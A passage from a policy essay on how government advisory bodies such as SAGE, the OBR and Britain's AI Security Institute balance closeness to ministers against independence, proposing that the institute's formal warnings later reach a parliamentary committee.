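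People who rely on an institute's tools can become its defenders. In April 2025 the American government almost let funding lapse for the catalogue that gives every publicly known software flaw a standard number. Security companies around the world use those numbers every day, and after a public outcry the government extended the contract within a day. Inspect, the British institute's testing software, would probably not get the same protection, because it is free to copy and its users could keep using it if the institute closed. They would mainly miss the updates and new tests. The institute could make users more dependent by restricting access to its tools, but fewer people would use them.

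### Closeness to political leaders

In autumn 2020 the scientists advising the British government on the pandemic had as much access to ministers as any adviser could expect. On 21 September their committee, SAGE, put a brief national lockdown on a shortlist of measures for the government to consider immediately. The Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, chose milder restrictions. The government published the advice on 12 October, and the next day the leader of the opposition, Keir Starmer, called for the lockdown. Johnson announced one on 31 October. Infections had risen steeply by then and may have forced the decision anyway, but people outside government could not have pointed out that he was rejecting his advisers' suggestion until the advice was published.

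Distance from government also has drawbacks. An adviser that learns about a policy when Parliament does can criticise it but can rarely improve it. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer has also advised the Prime Minister, so a finding can reach the Prime Minister the same day. This link depends on one person, whom a new prime minister could replace. Someone with both jobs may also hesitate to publish something that embarrasses Downing Street, though there is no sign that this has happened.

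The OBR gets much of the benefit of being close to government with less of the risk. The Treasury has agreed to give it ten weeks' notice of a full forecast, and it sees the main budget measures before Parliament does. It then publishes its own judgement, and the chancellor alone cannot dismiss its chair. The White House, by contrast, gained influence over the American centre's leadership and publications as it drew the centre's officials closer. The centre might still benefit from this closeness if Congress gave its director a protected term and the final say over what to publish.

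For a British institute, ministers could keep the adviser's access to the Prime Minister and let a parliamentary committee see any formal warning after a fixed period, with details that would help an attacker removed. The institute published its November 2026 letter because Burnham asked it to, but a prime minister who disliked the letter would not have been obliged to ask. Ministers might tell the institute less if they knew its warnings would eventually reach MPs, so the rule should cover only the institute's advice, not the private discussions around it.
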